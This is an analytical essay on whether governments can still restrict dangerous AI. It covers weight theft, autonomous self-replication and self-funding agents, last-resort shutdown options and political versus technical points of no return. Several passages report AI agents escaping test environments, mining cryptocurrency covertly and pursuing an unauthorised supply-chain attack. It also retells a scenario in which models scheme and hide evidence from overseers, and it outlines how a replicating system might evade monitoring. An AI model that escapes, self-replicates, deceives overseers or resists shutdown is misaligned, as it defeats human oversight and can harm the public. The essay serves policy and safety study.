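A developer that keeps its weights private can still lose them to thieves. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make theft harder, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Barnett thinks that if a small group obtained a copy, authorities might be able to stop it spreading further, but could rarely be sure they had succeeded.

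The same uncertainty remains if a developer honestly deletes a model. Inspectors can watch engineers erase the known copies, but they can't tell from this whether others exist. With nuclear material, they can at least compare the quantity produced with the quantity in storage, because removing plutonium from a vault reduces the amount left there. A similar comparison wouldn't reveal a copied model, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

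Barnett concludes that tamper-proof logs kept throughout training couldn't fully prove that no copies of a model remain, since someone might still extract the weights without leaving a trace. The developer has the best opportunity to do so and may also have the strongest motive, because it has paid for the model. The problem is worse between rival states. Neither China nor the United States would have much reason to believe the other's promise that a powerful model no longer existed.

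For that reason, Barnett thinks that creating a catastrophically dangerous model should probably trigger close surveillance of its developer and of the chips that could run it, even if nobody has released the model. This may not be enough, he says, because a copy could have left before the surveillance began. A permanent ban may therefore become technically impossible to enforce before anyone outside the company has heard of the model, though a temporary suspension of the official service would still work.

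### Whether a lost copy matters

Copies of a model lose value as better models come out, so a government may be able to tolerate some of them. Someone who stole GPT-4 in March 2023 would have had one of the best models in the world. By August 2025, the stolen copy would have lost almost all its value, because anyone could download gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141 on Epoch's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

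The ageing of AI models protects people best where attackers and defenders compete. With a lead of several months, defenders can use the newest hosted models to find and repair software flaws before open models can exploit them. Developers behind the leader also fall further behind if they can't learn from it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China's lag behind the United States at six to seven months, but estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies had been unable to copy methods, train on the outputs of American models or benefit from the leaders' work in other ways.

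A stolen model running on 13 H100s can serve far fewer users, or run far fewer AI agents at once, than a company with 100,000 of the chips can. Officials who control the large data centres could therefore still prevent large-scale use. That may be the most important restriction for a model whose main danger is that it could speed up AI research.

The argument is weaker for dangers that don't depend on the model being ahead of others. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as helpful three years later, unless vaccines or other defences have improved. Its abilities may grow, since users can train it further or connect it to better tools. In software, defenders don't always use their lead in time. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had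 received the fixes.

A worldwide ban on large training runs would stop the defenders' best models from improving, so a stolen copy of one would remain among the most capable systems. States considering a halt to AI development therefore have more reason than others to protect the weights of their leading models beforehand.

Today's open models are evidence that governments can tolerate some uncontrolled copies, since Epoch and AISI both find that the best of them are months behind the frontier. Whether governments can keep tolerating them depends on the worst harm the next open models could do. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. If an open model does match it and proves too dangerous to tolerate, no government will be able to withdraw it.

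## Systems that could keep themselves running, and the last-resort ways to stop them

A copy of an open model keeps running only while somebody wants it to, but a system capable of autonomous replication could obtain computing resources, copy itself onto them and keep running without human help. Authorities would be shutting down old copies while the system started new ones.

### What a system needs to survive

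*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides autonomous replication into making money, acquiring computing resources, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting when circumstances or security measures change. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) explains how an agent could fund its own replication. The agent's income has to cover the cost of running its model and storing its files. Once it has saved enough to rent another machine, it can start a copy there, and shutting down a single copy no longer stops the agent.

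A capable model is expensive to run. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, the 13 H100s needed to hold one of today's top open models cost about $24,000 a month. A smaller model costs less but would probably earn less too. An agent also has no legal identity, so it would struggle to open a bank account. *Self-Sovereign Agent* therefore describes agents that pay in cryptocurrency. This limits them to suppliers that accept it, and investigators could look for them there.

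An AI system that stole computing power would avoid these bills. Fortune (2026) reported in March that a Chinese AI agent had secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. But the machines' owner may notice the missing capacity and shut the system out.

A simple model shows what authorities would have to achieve. Suppose each copy starts r new copies, on average, before somebody shuts it down. After n generations, ten copies become about

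10 × rⁿ

Suppose a system starts with 10 copies, and each copy makes an average of r new ones before it is shut down. If r is 1.2, the expected number of copies after 20 generations is about 380. If r is 0.8, it is about 0.1, so the line has probably died out. Authorities can therefore stop the system without finding every copy at once, as long as they remove copies faster than it makes them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that this could get harder over time, because copies that are better at hiding or earning money would outlast the others.

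### The infrastructure behind it

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI system depends on, and he proposes containing such a system by cutting it off from them. He thinks a system would need all five to operate worldwide, though some of them might be enough for it to survive in one region. People still do essential work in all five.

| Infrastructure | What the system gets from it | Work that people still do |
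| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres | Chips to run on | Replacing failed parts, maintaining cooling |
| Networks | Contact between copies, access to money and new machines | Repairing cables and exchanges |
| Autonomous robots | Physical labour | Building and servicing the robots |
| Production | New chips, robots and spare parts | Mining, engineering, factory work |
| Power | Electricity | Running plants, supplying fuel, repairing lines |

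If everybody stopped this work, the power supply would probably fail long before the chips wore out. But to stop maintaining only the AI system, workers would have to know which machines it runs on. A technician who replaces a broken disk usually doesn't know whose software runs on it, and a system that pays its rent gets the same maintenance as any other customer. Withdrawing labour from all five kinds of infrastructure would also cut off everyone else who relies on them.

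The need for human labour therefore strongly limits a system that tries to operate without people, but does little to restrict one that hides among ordinary customers.

### What the tests have measured

AISI tests for these abilities with RepliBench, a set of tasks that cover obtaining a model's weights and computing power, copying the model onto new machines and staying there. In December 2025 it published results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI's blog listed no newer replication results as of late October 2026, so these figures come from models much older than the current ones.

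The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. The tasks are simplified, and AISI simulates outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers where possible. It treats failure as more informative than success, because a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that can do them might still fail to combine them.

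A rough calculation illustrates the gap. If replication takes four steps in a row and a system has a 60% chance at each, it gets through all four only 13% of the time. It may be able to try again, though. Let s be its chance of success on one attempt and d the chance that a failed attempt gets it caught and stopped. If it keeps trying until one or the other happens, its chance of succeeding is

s / (s + (1 − s) × d)

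If s is 13% and each failure has a 10% chance of getting the system caught, the system eventually succeeds about 60% of the time. If that chance rises to 50%, it succeeds about 23% of the time. Good monitoring can therefore offset much of a system's ability. The steps in this example are invented, and RepliBench doesn't measure how likely a system is to be caught.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents carried out every step of hacking and copying themselves. All the models that succeeded are publicly available, so even people with few resources may soon be able to release such an agent on purpose. A frontier system acting on its own initiative would face more barriers, because it would first have to get its weights out of the company or recreate them, and then find much more hardware to run on.

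The length of the tasks a model can complete is another measure of progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites an estimate that autonomous replication requires a model to handle tasks that take a person weeks. In August 2025, METR found that GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites METR for a doubling time of roughly four months. At that rate, the task length would reach about 37 hours, roughly a working week, in December 2026 and nearly four working weeks by August 2027. These dates are extrapolations, and a model that can finish long software tasks might still be bad at avoiding investigators.

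According to PulseAugur's automated summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR's researchers thought in 2024 that authorities probably couldn't shut down well-hidden groups of rogue AI systems. They still gave low priority to a dedicated test threshold for this danger and chose to measure general autonomy and the ability to adapt.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies that addressed it gave conflicting evidence. None of the studies closely matched real-world conditions, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that researchers can't responsibly test the most dangerous abilities under such conditions. That suspicion is reasonable,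 because it would be irresponsible to release a self-copying system to test whether the authorities could stop it.

### Whether a system would try

A model that can replicate may not try to. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI said there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* mentions frontier agents that had attempted replication in controlled evaluations. Both can be true if the experimenters' instructions or set-up prompted those attempts.

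Since then, AI agents have taken serious unauthorised actions. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which tampers with software or services that other people rely on. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face first escaped a restricted test environment, then moved around the internet unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

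An agent that gets onto the internet has not necessarily copied itself. It usually still runs on its developer's chips, so the developer can stop it by switching off the model. The OpenAI case is more worrying because it suggests that detection can be slow. Four days would give a system that could replicate plenty of time to start copies elsewhere.

### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the US government could do if such a system had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, chose three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. He left out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, though these would be better if officials knew where the system was.

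The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would detonate nuclear warheads in space, sending damaging voltages through wires and electronics on the ground. Each explosion would deliver a strong pulse to only about 100,000 square kilometres beneath it, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

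Even then, the chips might survive. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the strength of the field about tenfold, and large data centres may be shielded about as well. Vermeer sees no practical way to find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. The pulse could well wreck power lines, which would hurt the AI system but also deprive people of the electricity and communications they needed to fight it. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that this option could meet all the conditions for success.

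Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the system to spread and for its copies to coordinate. The companies at the core of the network could do this by no longer announcing the routes that data takes to reach them. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable system might set up its own routes.

Officials could instead disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. That may be easier, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its main servers have their headquarters in the United States. But many other servers keep temporary copies, so most lookups would still work for about a day. A machine can also use the numerical addresses directly, since the names exist mainly for people's convenience.

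Physically disconnecting the whole internet is not feasible because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as private links and satellites. Vermeer thinks disabling the busiest exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but some routes would always remain.

Any of these shutdowns would disrupt payments, industrial controls, emergency services and armed forces. The shutdowns would also leave copies of the system in place, so people would have to find and remove them without using the internet.

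Vermeer's third option is to send specialised AI against the rogue system. One type, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue system needs. The other, a "hunter/killer" AI, would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them. Governments could run a hunter/killer AI on large data centres, while the rogue system might be limited to machines it could break into.

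Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI would do less damage than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, but nobody has built either. A hunter/killer AI might need as much independence as the system it was chasing, so its makers could lose control of it too. Vermeer would like digital vermin to have a kill switch, but the rogue system might find the switch and use it. Gruetzemacher thinks both tools would be more useful for clearing out a system after it has been contained, because neither can immediately cut it off from power, chips or networks.

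Vermeer suggests that governments could combine the options, starting with AI tools and keeping the pulse for last. But he concludes that the existing options are unlikely to work reliably, and that coordinating with other countries before a crisis would create better ones.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also tested how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency over two months from the spring of 2025. Fifty people played the senior members of the US National Security Council. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

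In the first part, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

Participants could not settle on a response to the attack because they didn't know who had launched it. If China had, they wanted to mobilise forces to deter it from further moves, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI system had, they wanted China's help to lock down networks and stop the system from spreading. They thought doing both would be very hard. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

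After learning who was responsible, participants in every run wanted to attack the rogue agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulses. They had no list of the systems that most needed disconnecting and doubted that the government could shut them down selectively. In two runs, some participants wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

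The exercise can't show how likely such a crisis is, and its designers deliberately withheld the attacker's identity. Participants thought an effective response might be almost impossible, but that view depends on the scenario's assumption that the agents had already spread everywhere. The exercise is more useful for showing that experienced people who all wanted to act still chose incompatible actions. They were stuck at the second of the six steps from danger to shutdown, agreeing on what the danger was, and the system would have kept spreading in the meantime.

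*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. It also found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

### From "impossible" to "extremely costly"

Gruetzemacher's framework sorts responses to a hostile AI system into three classes. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures shut down groups of data centres, parts of the network or fleets of robots. Class 2 measures shut down power and production on a huge scale, with catastrophic harm to people who depend on them. He would move up a class when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the stronger measures would cause.

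That rule could be dangerously slow against a system that is still spreading. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on machines that people can identify. The system may do little damage in that time, so his rule would not yet justify Class 1 measures. Weeks later it could have copies in many countries, and even Class 2 measures might fail. Officials would do better to base their response on expected harm than on harm already done.

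A system that is easy to stop at first can therefore become extremely disruptive to stop, and then impossible, simply because time passes. There isn't a sharp line between the last two stages either. Gruetzemacher notes that people could be almost certain of eliminating a system if they kept networks switched off and replaced the equipment, but he doubts that anyone would do this unless the incident had already brought humanity close to extinction. In practice, a system that can be stopped only this way may be no different from one that can't be stopped.

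Preparing in advance could keep a shutdown possible even against a very capable system. Gruetzemacher suggests building robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation, enforced by a hardware check that software can't override. He would also give power stations and grids physical shutdown controls that can't be bypassed over a network, and require two people to be present to restart them.

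He also recommends preparing for the harm a shutdown would cause, especially to supplies of food, medicine and power. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but according to Gruetzemacher, no state has acted on their findings.

Both kinds of preparation make the inequality (p₀ − p₁) × H > C easier to satisfy. Physical controls make a shutdown more effective, which lowers p₁, and food reserves make it less harmful, which lowers C. In an example with invented figures, a rogue system has a 20% chance of causing €10 trillion of damage, and officials are considering a month-long power shutdown.

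| Preparation | Chance of disaster after the shutdown | Expected harm avoided | Cost of the shutdown | Worth doing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | €1 trillion | €3 trillion | No |
| Physical controls only | 2% | €1.8 trillion | €3 trillion | No |
| Food reserves and backups only | 10% | €1 trillion | €1.5 trillion | No |
| Both | 2% | €1.8 trillion | €1.5 trillion | Yes |

Both preparations are needed here. A country that installed the controls but stored no food would be protected against crossing the technical threshold but could still cross the political one.

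Gruetzemacher expects preparation to deter hostile AI systems as well, because they would be less sure of succeeding. This is speculative, since nobody knows whether such a system would weigh risks the way a cautious government does. One reason for doubt, from his own paper, is that a system that expects its developer to replace it soon may be willing to gamble.

National preparations also have limited reach, because a system with copies in many countries could survive one country's shutdown. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework barely addresses international coordination. He peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, and Vermeer co-wrote the report on the Robot Insurgency exercise, so the broad agreement between these three works is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be.

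### Doubts about the danger

Some experts think this scenario is far-fetched. Lindsay (2025), who studies cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, puts the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2041 at approximately zero in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. He uses the term to mean a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in every area. He argues that computers can't commit themselves to anything because they don't "give a damn", and that AI companies and defence contractors profit from exaggerating what the technology will do.

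The commercial motive is real, but a system can be hard to remove without having general intelligence or commitments. Computer worms have neither and still spread. Gruetzemacher's scenarios include a swarm of fairly unsophisticated agents that survive because they are numerous and widely spread. Lindsay is more persuasive when he points out that data infrastructure relies on land, labour and capital, so a system is unlikely to be able to survive without people any time soon.

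In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Vermeer also argued that it would not be easy for an AI system to cause human extinction. This is consistent with his pessimism about the last resorts, because a system could be far too weak to kill everyone but still too widespread to remove.

Other researchers accept that such a system is possible but think people could contain it. Gruetzemacher draws on RAND work arguing that defenders don't have to outsmart a superintelligent system if their security rests on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a similarly optimistic RAND paper. It points out that defences that could stop a superintelligent system from doing harm would also work against one controlled by a rogue state, and would make even openly released models much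 less dangerous.

Security engineering of this kind would leave people as the weak point. A system that couldn't break an authorisation code might persuade an engineer to enter it. But anyone the system approaches might report it, which raises d in the earlier formula, the chance that a failed attempt gets the system caught.

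## Which threshold comes first, and whether either can be crossed back

Suppose strong evidence emerges that an AI system is dangerous. Let p be the chance that a government then adopts and enforces a restriction in time, and q the chance that the restriction, once enforced, stops the system. (Both letters stood for other things in earlier formulas.) The chance of stopping the system is

p × q

A country has passed the political threshold for a restriction when p is close to zero, and the technical threshold when q is close to zero.

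Two hypothetical countries each start with p at 80% and q at 90%, which gives them a 72% chance of stopping a dangerous system. One comes to depend on the system so heavily that p falls to 5%. In the other, thieves copy the weights and spread them abroad, and q falls to 5%. Each government can now pay for either a political programme, such as backup procedures for hospitals, or a technical one, such as better tracking of chips. The political programme would raise p by 40 percentage points and the technical programme would raise q by the same amount, up to a maximum of 100%.

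| Country (invented figures) | p | q | Chance of stopping the system | After the political programme | After the technical programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depends on the system | 5% | 90% | 4.5% | 40.5% | 5% |
| Lost the weights to thieves | 80% | 5% | 4% | 5% | 36% |

The two countries are in almost equally bad positions, and the wrong programme would leave either one there. Perfect technical controls would hardly help the dependent country, because its government would almost never order their use. Even if every legislator in the other country supported restricting the system, copies could still be running abroad.

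### The time available

A restriction can also fail because it comes too late. To succeed, a government has to satisfy

time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out < T

where T is the time the system needs to get out of reach, for example by spreading copies of itself. In the Fable 5 case, officials needed about a day to decide and act. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face moved around the internet for four days before anyone stopped them. With both delays together, a government would need five days, which is fast enough if the system needs a week to spread but not if it needs three days.

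The time a dangerous system needs to get out of reach, T, can shrink even if a country's institutions don't change. Suppose T is 24 months today and halves every year as systems improve. A government that needs six months to respond would run out of time after two years. Halving its response time to three months would gain it only one more year.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly compares what AI systems can do with society's capacity to monitor and interrupt them, and calls the difference the capability–control gap. The gap's trend doesn't show whether control is adequate, because safeguards may still have some margin as the gap widens, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. The paper acknowledges that neither side of the gap has an agreed unit. Comparing times avoids that problem, since both sides of the inequality are in days, although T is very hard to estimate for a system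 that nobody has seen escape.

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, partly to give governments enough time to make policy. But people would also have a decade to become dependent on the systems they already had, so a slowdown could lengthen T while p was falling.

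### Vulnerable before anything goes wrong

A society can lose most of its time to respond before any incident occurs. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable AI system already has, or could get by itself, enough access and resources to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it.

Stix and colleagues describe two routes into it. People may give a system wide powers over important work because that is profitable or because a rival is doing the same. Or the system may gain access that nobody meant it to have, for instance by exploiting security flaws. The trigger could then be misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its makers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction, which could still happen if misalignment were solved. Their example of a malfunction is a rare string of characters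 that made some older GPT models explain the word "distribute" when users asked what the string meant.

A vulnerable society may not have crossed either threshold. It could still stop the system by withdrawing its permissions. But the commercial and military pressures that led people to grant those permissions also discourage them from withdrawing them, so p is probably falling already. T is also short, because the system doesn't need time to acquire access after the trigger.

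Stix and colleagues expect most paths out of this state to end in a loss of control, since each change to a system or its use could trigger one. How quickly that happens depends on the risk from each change, which they don't estimate. If each change independently had a 1% chance of setting off a disaster, the chance of at least one in 100 changes would be 63%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it would be about 10%. Stix and colleagues recommend avoiding vulnerability where possible and otherwise using testing, monitoring and emergency plans to hold off disaster indefinitely. That would be hard to sustain for decades, but the position is less hopeless than their powder keg metaphor suggests, because people can also reduce the chance of a trigger over time.

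### When the political threshold comes first

Alfour expects the political threshold to come first, and for hosted systems he is probably right. A system only has to be useful for people to start depending on it and for its makers to become rich enough to lobby. Before a hosted system can avoid being shut down, it has to escape or be stolen from its developer's computers and then survive elsewhere.

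*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, illustrates this order. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds signs in September 2027 that its best model, Agent-4, is secretly working against it. The safety team wants to stop using the model, and in October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press. The government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to decide. The evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

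Two changed votes would have reversed that decision, and stronger evidence might have changed them. In the story, the United States has therefore not yet crossed the political threshold, which concerns what a society would do with strong evidence. It seems to cross that threshold in November, when Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, starts making sure that no evidence appears that would alarm the committee. By December, senior officials talk to Agent-5 for hours a day, and losing it would feel to them like losing both a laptop and a best friend.

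In *AI 2027*, people could probably still "pull the plug" that December if they tried, but the story describes that month as probably the last in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. In 2028, Agent-5 moves into the armed forces and begins directing the construction of robot factories, and q also falls.

The story can't show that events would happen in this order, because its authors chose the order. They also think AI progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they describe. The roughly two months between the vote and the last chance could then become most of a year, or less than two weeks. A government that needs six months to reverse a bad decision could recover in the slow version but not in the fast one.

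In the scenario's other ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. A later story, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), explores what could happen if Agent-4 resisted. A 10–0 committee vote for a shutdown would have raised p to nearly 100%, but it would not have helped much if the model could already evade the order.

### When the technical threshold comes first

For models that anyone can download, the technical threshold usually comes first. A ban on using such a model would fail even if the country had never depended on it and parliament passed the ban unanimously.

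The same can happen in secret. Barnett warns that without better reporting, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before government officials knew it existed. By then a permanent ban on the model might be unenforceable, and a government could have had p at 95% for years without getting the chance to act on it.

A worldwide ban on training more powerful systems fits neither order well. Governments have probably never been able to agree on one, so p has been low from the start, while q is falling as chips spread and training gets cheaper. Whether this restriction can ever be imposed depends on states becoming willing to adopt it before it stops being technically possible.

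### How each failure brings on the other

Barnett lists 15 developments, which he calls pathways, that could end governments' ability to restrain AI. He marks where one could directly cause another and where one would make another worse.

Several of the political failures Barnett describes lead directly to technical ones. If states refuse inspections, limits on research may collapse and somebody may build a catastrophically dangerous model. Those limits can also fail if there is no credible punishment for breaking them. Shifts in world politics could have a similar effect. His most extreme example is a war between the United States and China, which would rule out even basic diplomacy and make each side want more advanced AI in the hope of a decisive military advantage.

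Technical failures can also cause political ones. If someone finds a way to fool the monitors on AI chips, states may stop trusting inspections and refuse them. Untracked chips and training spread over small sites also make refusals more likely, because inspectors have to search more places and ask for more access. Barnett marks eight of the other 14 pathways as making states more likely to refuse inspections or adding to the effects of a refusal, and five of those eight are technical.

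A technical failure can also leave officials dependent on restrictions that they are unlikely to order. Suppose there is a 70% chance that officials order raids on data centres (p) and a 90% chance that the raids work if ordered (q), giving a 63% chance of success. The system then spreads, and q for raids drops to 5%. A month-long power shutdown might still have a 60% chance of working, but officials have only a 5% chance of ordering one, so its overall chance of success is 3%. Political reluctance is now the main obstacle to the restriction that could still work, even though voters and ministers are no less willing to act than before.

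### Barnett's ratings

Barnett also rates how easily governments could reverse each pathway. He considers five of the 15 almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking and monitoring chips | Someone subverts the monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production | |
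| Limits on training | | Training spreads over small sites; research limits fail | Training keeps getting more efficient; new methods make the limits ineffective |
| Dangerous models | | | A developer trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can run autonomously |
| Politics | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; deterrence is too weak | Society depends on AI or the public supports its development; world politics changes | |

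All five pathways in the last column are technical, and each involves knowledge or files that people can copy. Nobody can make everyone forget a training method or prove that a file no longer exists. The political failures are mostly decisions, which the same people or their successors can change.

The ratings are Barnett's own judgement, and he attaches no timescale to them. They also don't always match his text. He rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but writes that the widespread proliferation of chips might be effectively irreversible.

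The ratings also concern a ban on training more powerful systems, which would let people keep today's models. Switching off a system that is already in use may therefore be harder than the "difficult" rating for dependence suggests.

### How permanent a political loss is

Alfour thinks crossing the political threshold is roughly as irreversible as crossing the technical one, which seems to contradict Barnett's table. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) offers some theoretical support for Alfour, using a mathematical model of societies that hand their skills over to AI. In the model, the less of a skill a society still has, the more slowly it relearns it, and relearning almost stops when almost none is left. A society in the model that has delegated a skill for ten years needs centuries of practice without AI to recover it.

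Recovery takes much longer from a low starting level. If a skill grew by 10% a year, a country that had kept half of it would need about seven years to get back to its former level, while one that had kept 1% would need about 48 years.

*The enrichment paradox* presents irreversibility as a mathematical result, but the result depends on a model of learning that omits many ways to recover a lost skill. A hospital could bring back retired staff, read old manuals or hire people from a country that had kept the skill. Pentagon staff went back to Excel within weeks of the order to drop Claude, although they had used Claude for less than a year. The model is most worrying for skills that every country abandons for a generation. The paper recommends regular "fire drills" without AI, which would help even if its estimate of centuries for recovery is far too high.

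Barnett and Alfour are easier to reconcile if a political loss is reversible but takes time to reverse. Let r be the chance that political will returns in a given year. If it doesn't return, let s be the chance that the country crosses the technical threshold that year. The chance that political will returns before it is too late is

r / (r + (1 − r) × s)

With r at 20% and s at 10%, the chance is 71%. If faster technical progress raises s to 40%, the chance falls to 38%, even though voters and governments are as likely to change their minds as before. A refusal of inspections may last only five years, but a model trained in those years could remain dangerous long after the inspectors return. Barnett therefore seems right that most political failures are reversible in themselves, but Alfour could still be right about their consequences if technical change is fast enough.

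### "Political will fluctuates"

A commenter on Alfour's essay objected that political will comes and goes. Governments that don't want to restrict AI today might want to next year and lose interest again the year after, so it is unclear why any moment should count as a point of no return.

Alfour accepted that he had explained this badly. He meant a time when institutions are so captive that "there's not really any independent will to govern left", not one when nobody happens to want regulation. Elections, courts and newspapers might still exist, but the people running them would depend too much on AI companies or AI systems to act against them.

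That idea is coherent and answers the objection in principle, but it makes the political threshold much harder to reach than a run of failed bills would suggest. The United States in 2026 doesn't fit the description, because an administration that opposes slowing AI down still took a frontier model offline within about a day of a warning, and legislators from both parties are sponsoring bills that the industry dislikes. Alfour is more pessimistic about other countries. He thinks a single G20 member could once have made banning superintelligence a priority, and that such leadership is now inconceivable. The commenter replied with several ways it could still happen, including an order from China's leader and an election victory for opponents of AI after mass job losses.

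These examples show that political will can return, but not that it would return soon enough. In many democracies, the next election could be up to four years away. If a system can escape technical control within one year, a country may be unable to stop it even though its institutions are free and its voters would eventually have chosen to.

### No return for whom, and by what means?

A commenter on Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* asks, as an analogy, when it becomes too late to stop a one-kilogram ball falling to the ground. The answer depends on what is available to catch it. The ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second, so a net that can absorb 49 units can stop it during the first five seconds, and a net twice as strong can stop it during the first ten.

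The commenter objects that people treat the point of no return as a property of the ball, then use it to decide how strong a net to buy. That reasoning is circular, because a stronger net moves the point. Kokotajlo agreed with the substance but thought most readers already understood it. He also pointed out that he had defined the point relative to a "we" whose influence could shrink.

A threshold has a reasonably clear meaning once it is tied to a specific restriction and the people who would impose it, as in "the point at which the US government can no longer suspend this hosted model". But the commenter's warning about circularity still applies to planning. A forecast that a country will cross the technical threshold in 2029 assumes a certain level of preparation. If the country then installs physical shutdown controls at its power stations and data centres, it may cross the threshold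 years later, and the 2029 date is no longer a good guide to how much more it should spend on preparation.

### Loss without a date

The same commenter doubted that anyone could name a day on which everything went wrong, because people lose influence through countless events. A pessimist, the commenter said, could say that most of it was lost long ago, such as when OpenAI was founded, or when the mathematician Norbert Wiener failed to drop everything in 1960 and work on aligning machines with human aims. Kokotajlo replied that he measures the loss against the influence people have now, so the point of no return is when most of that is gone. Another participant defended the date as a simplification that stops people from making plans that would produce results too late.

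*Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), by the research group EleutherAI, supports the commenter's view of a gradual loss. It models AI systems that help build later ones. Their cooperative work makes the later systems easier to oversee, and their uncooperative work makes this harder. In the model, continued human control depends on monitoring and repairs keeping pace, and there is no single event at which people hand control over.

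EleutherAI ran many simulations with different assumptions, and in some of them gradual change happened quickly. Among those in which more than 20% of the AI work ended up uncooperative, half passed 20% within about 1.4 years of when AI contributed as much to AI development as people did. The fastest quarter took about five months or less, and the slowest quarter took over three years. EleutherAI acknowledges that its equations are smooth by design and that several important inputs rest on weak evidence. The model also keeps policy fixed, so it leaves out sudden events such as a war, a stolen model or a close committee vote.

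A society can lose much of its ability to stop a dangerous system without crossing either threshold. If p and q both fall from 90% to 60% over ten years, the chance of stopping the system, p × q, falls from 81% to 36%. By then, the government would still probably order a shutdown, and a shutdown would still probably work if ordered, but the system would more likely than not keep running.

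## Indicators that a threshold is near or has been crossed

Nobody can directly observe the chance that a government would order a shutdown, or the chance that the shutdown would work. Officials have to infer both from things they can measure, such as how long the last order took or how many chips a model needs.

### What makes an indicator useful

Some obvious indicators would probably change too late to warn that a threshold is near. One example is a fall in the number of researchers that AI companies employ. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that as AI systems take over AI research, headcount could stay high or even rise for as long as some essential part of the work still needs people. It might fall only when there is little left for people to do.

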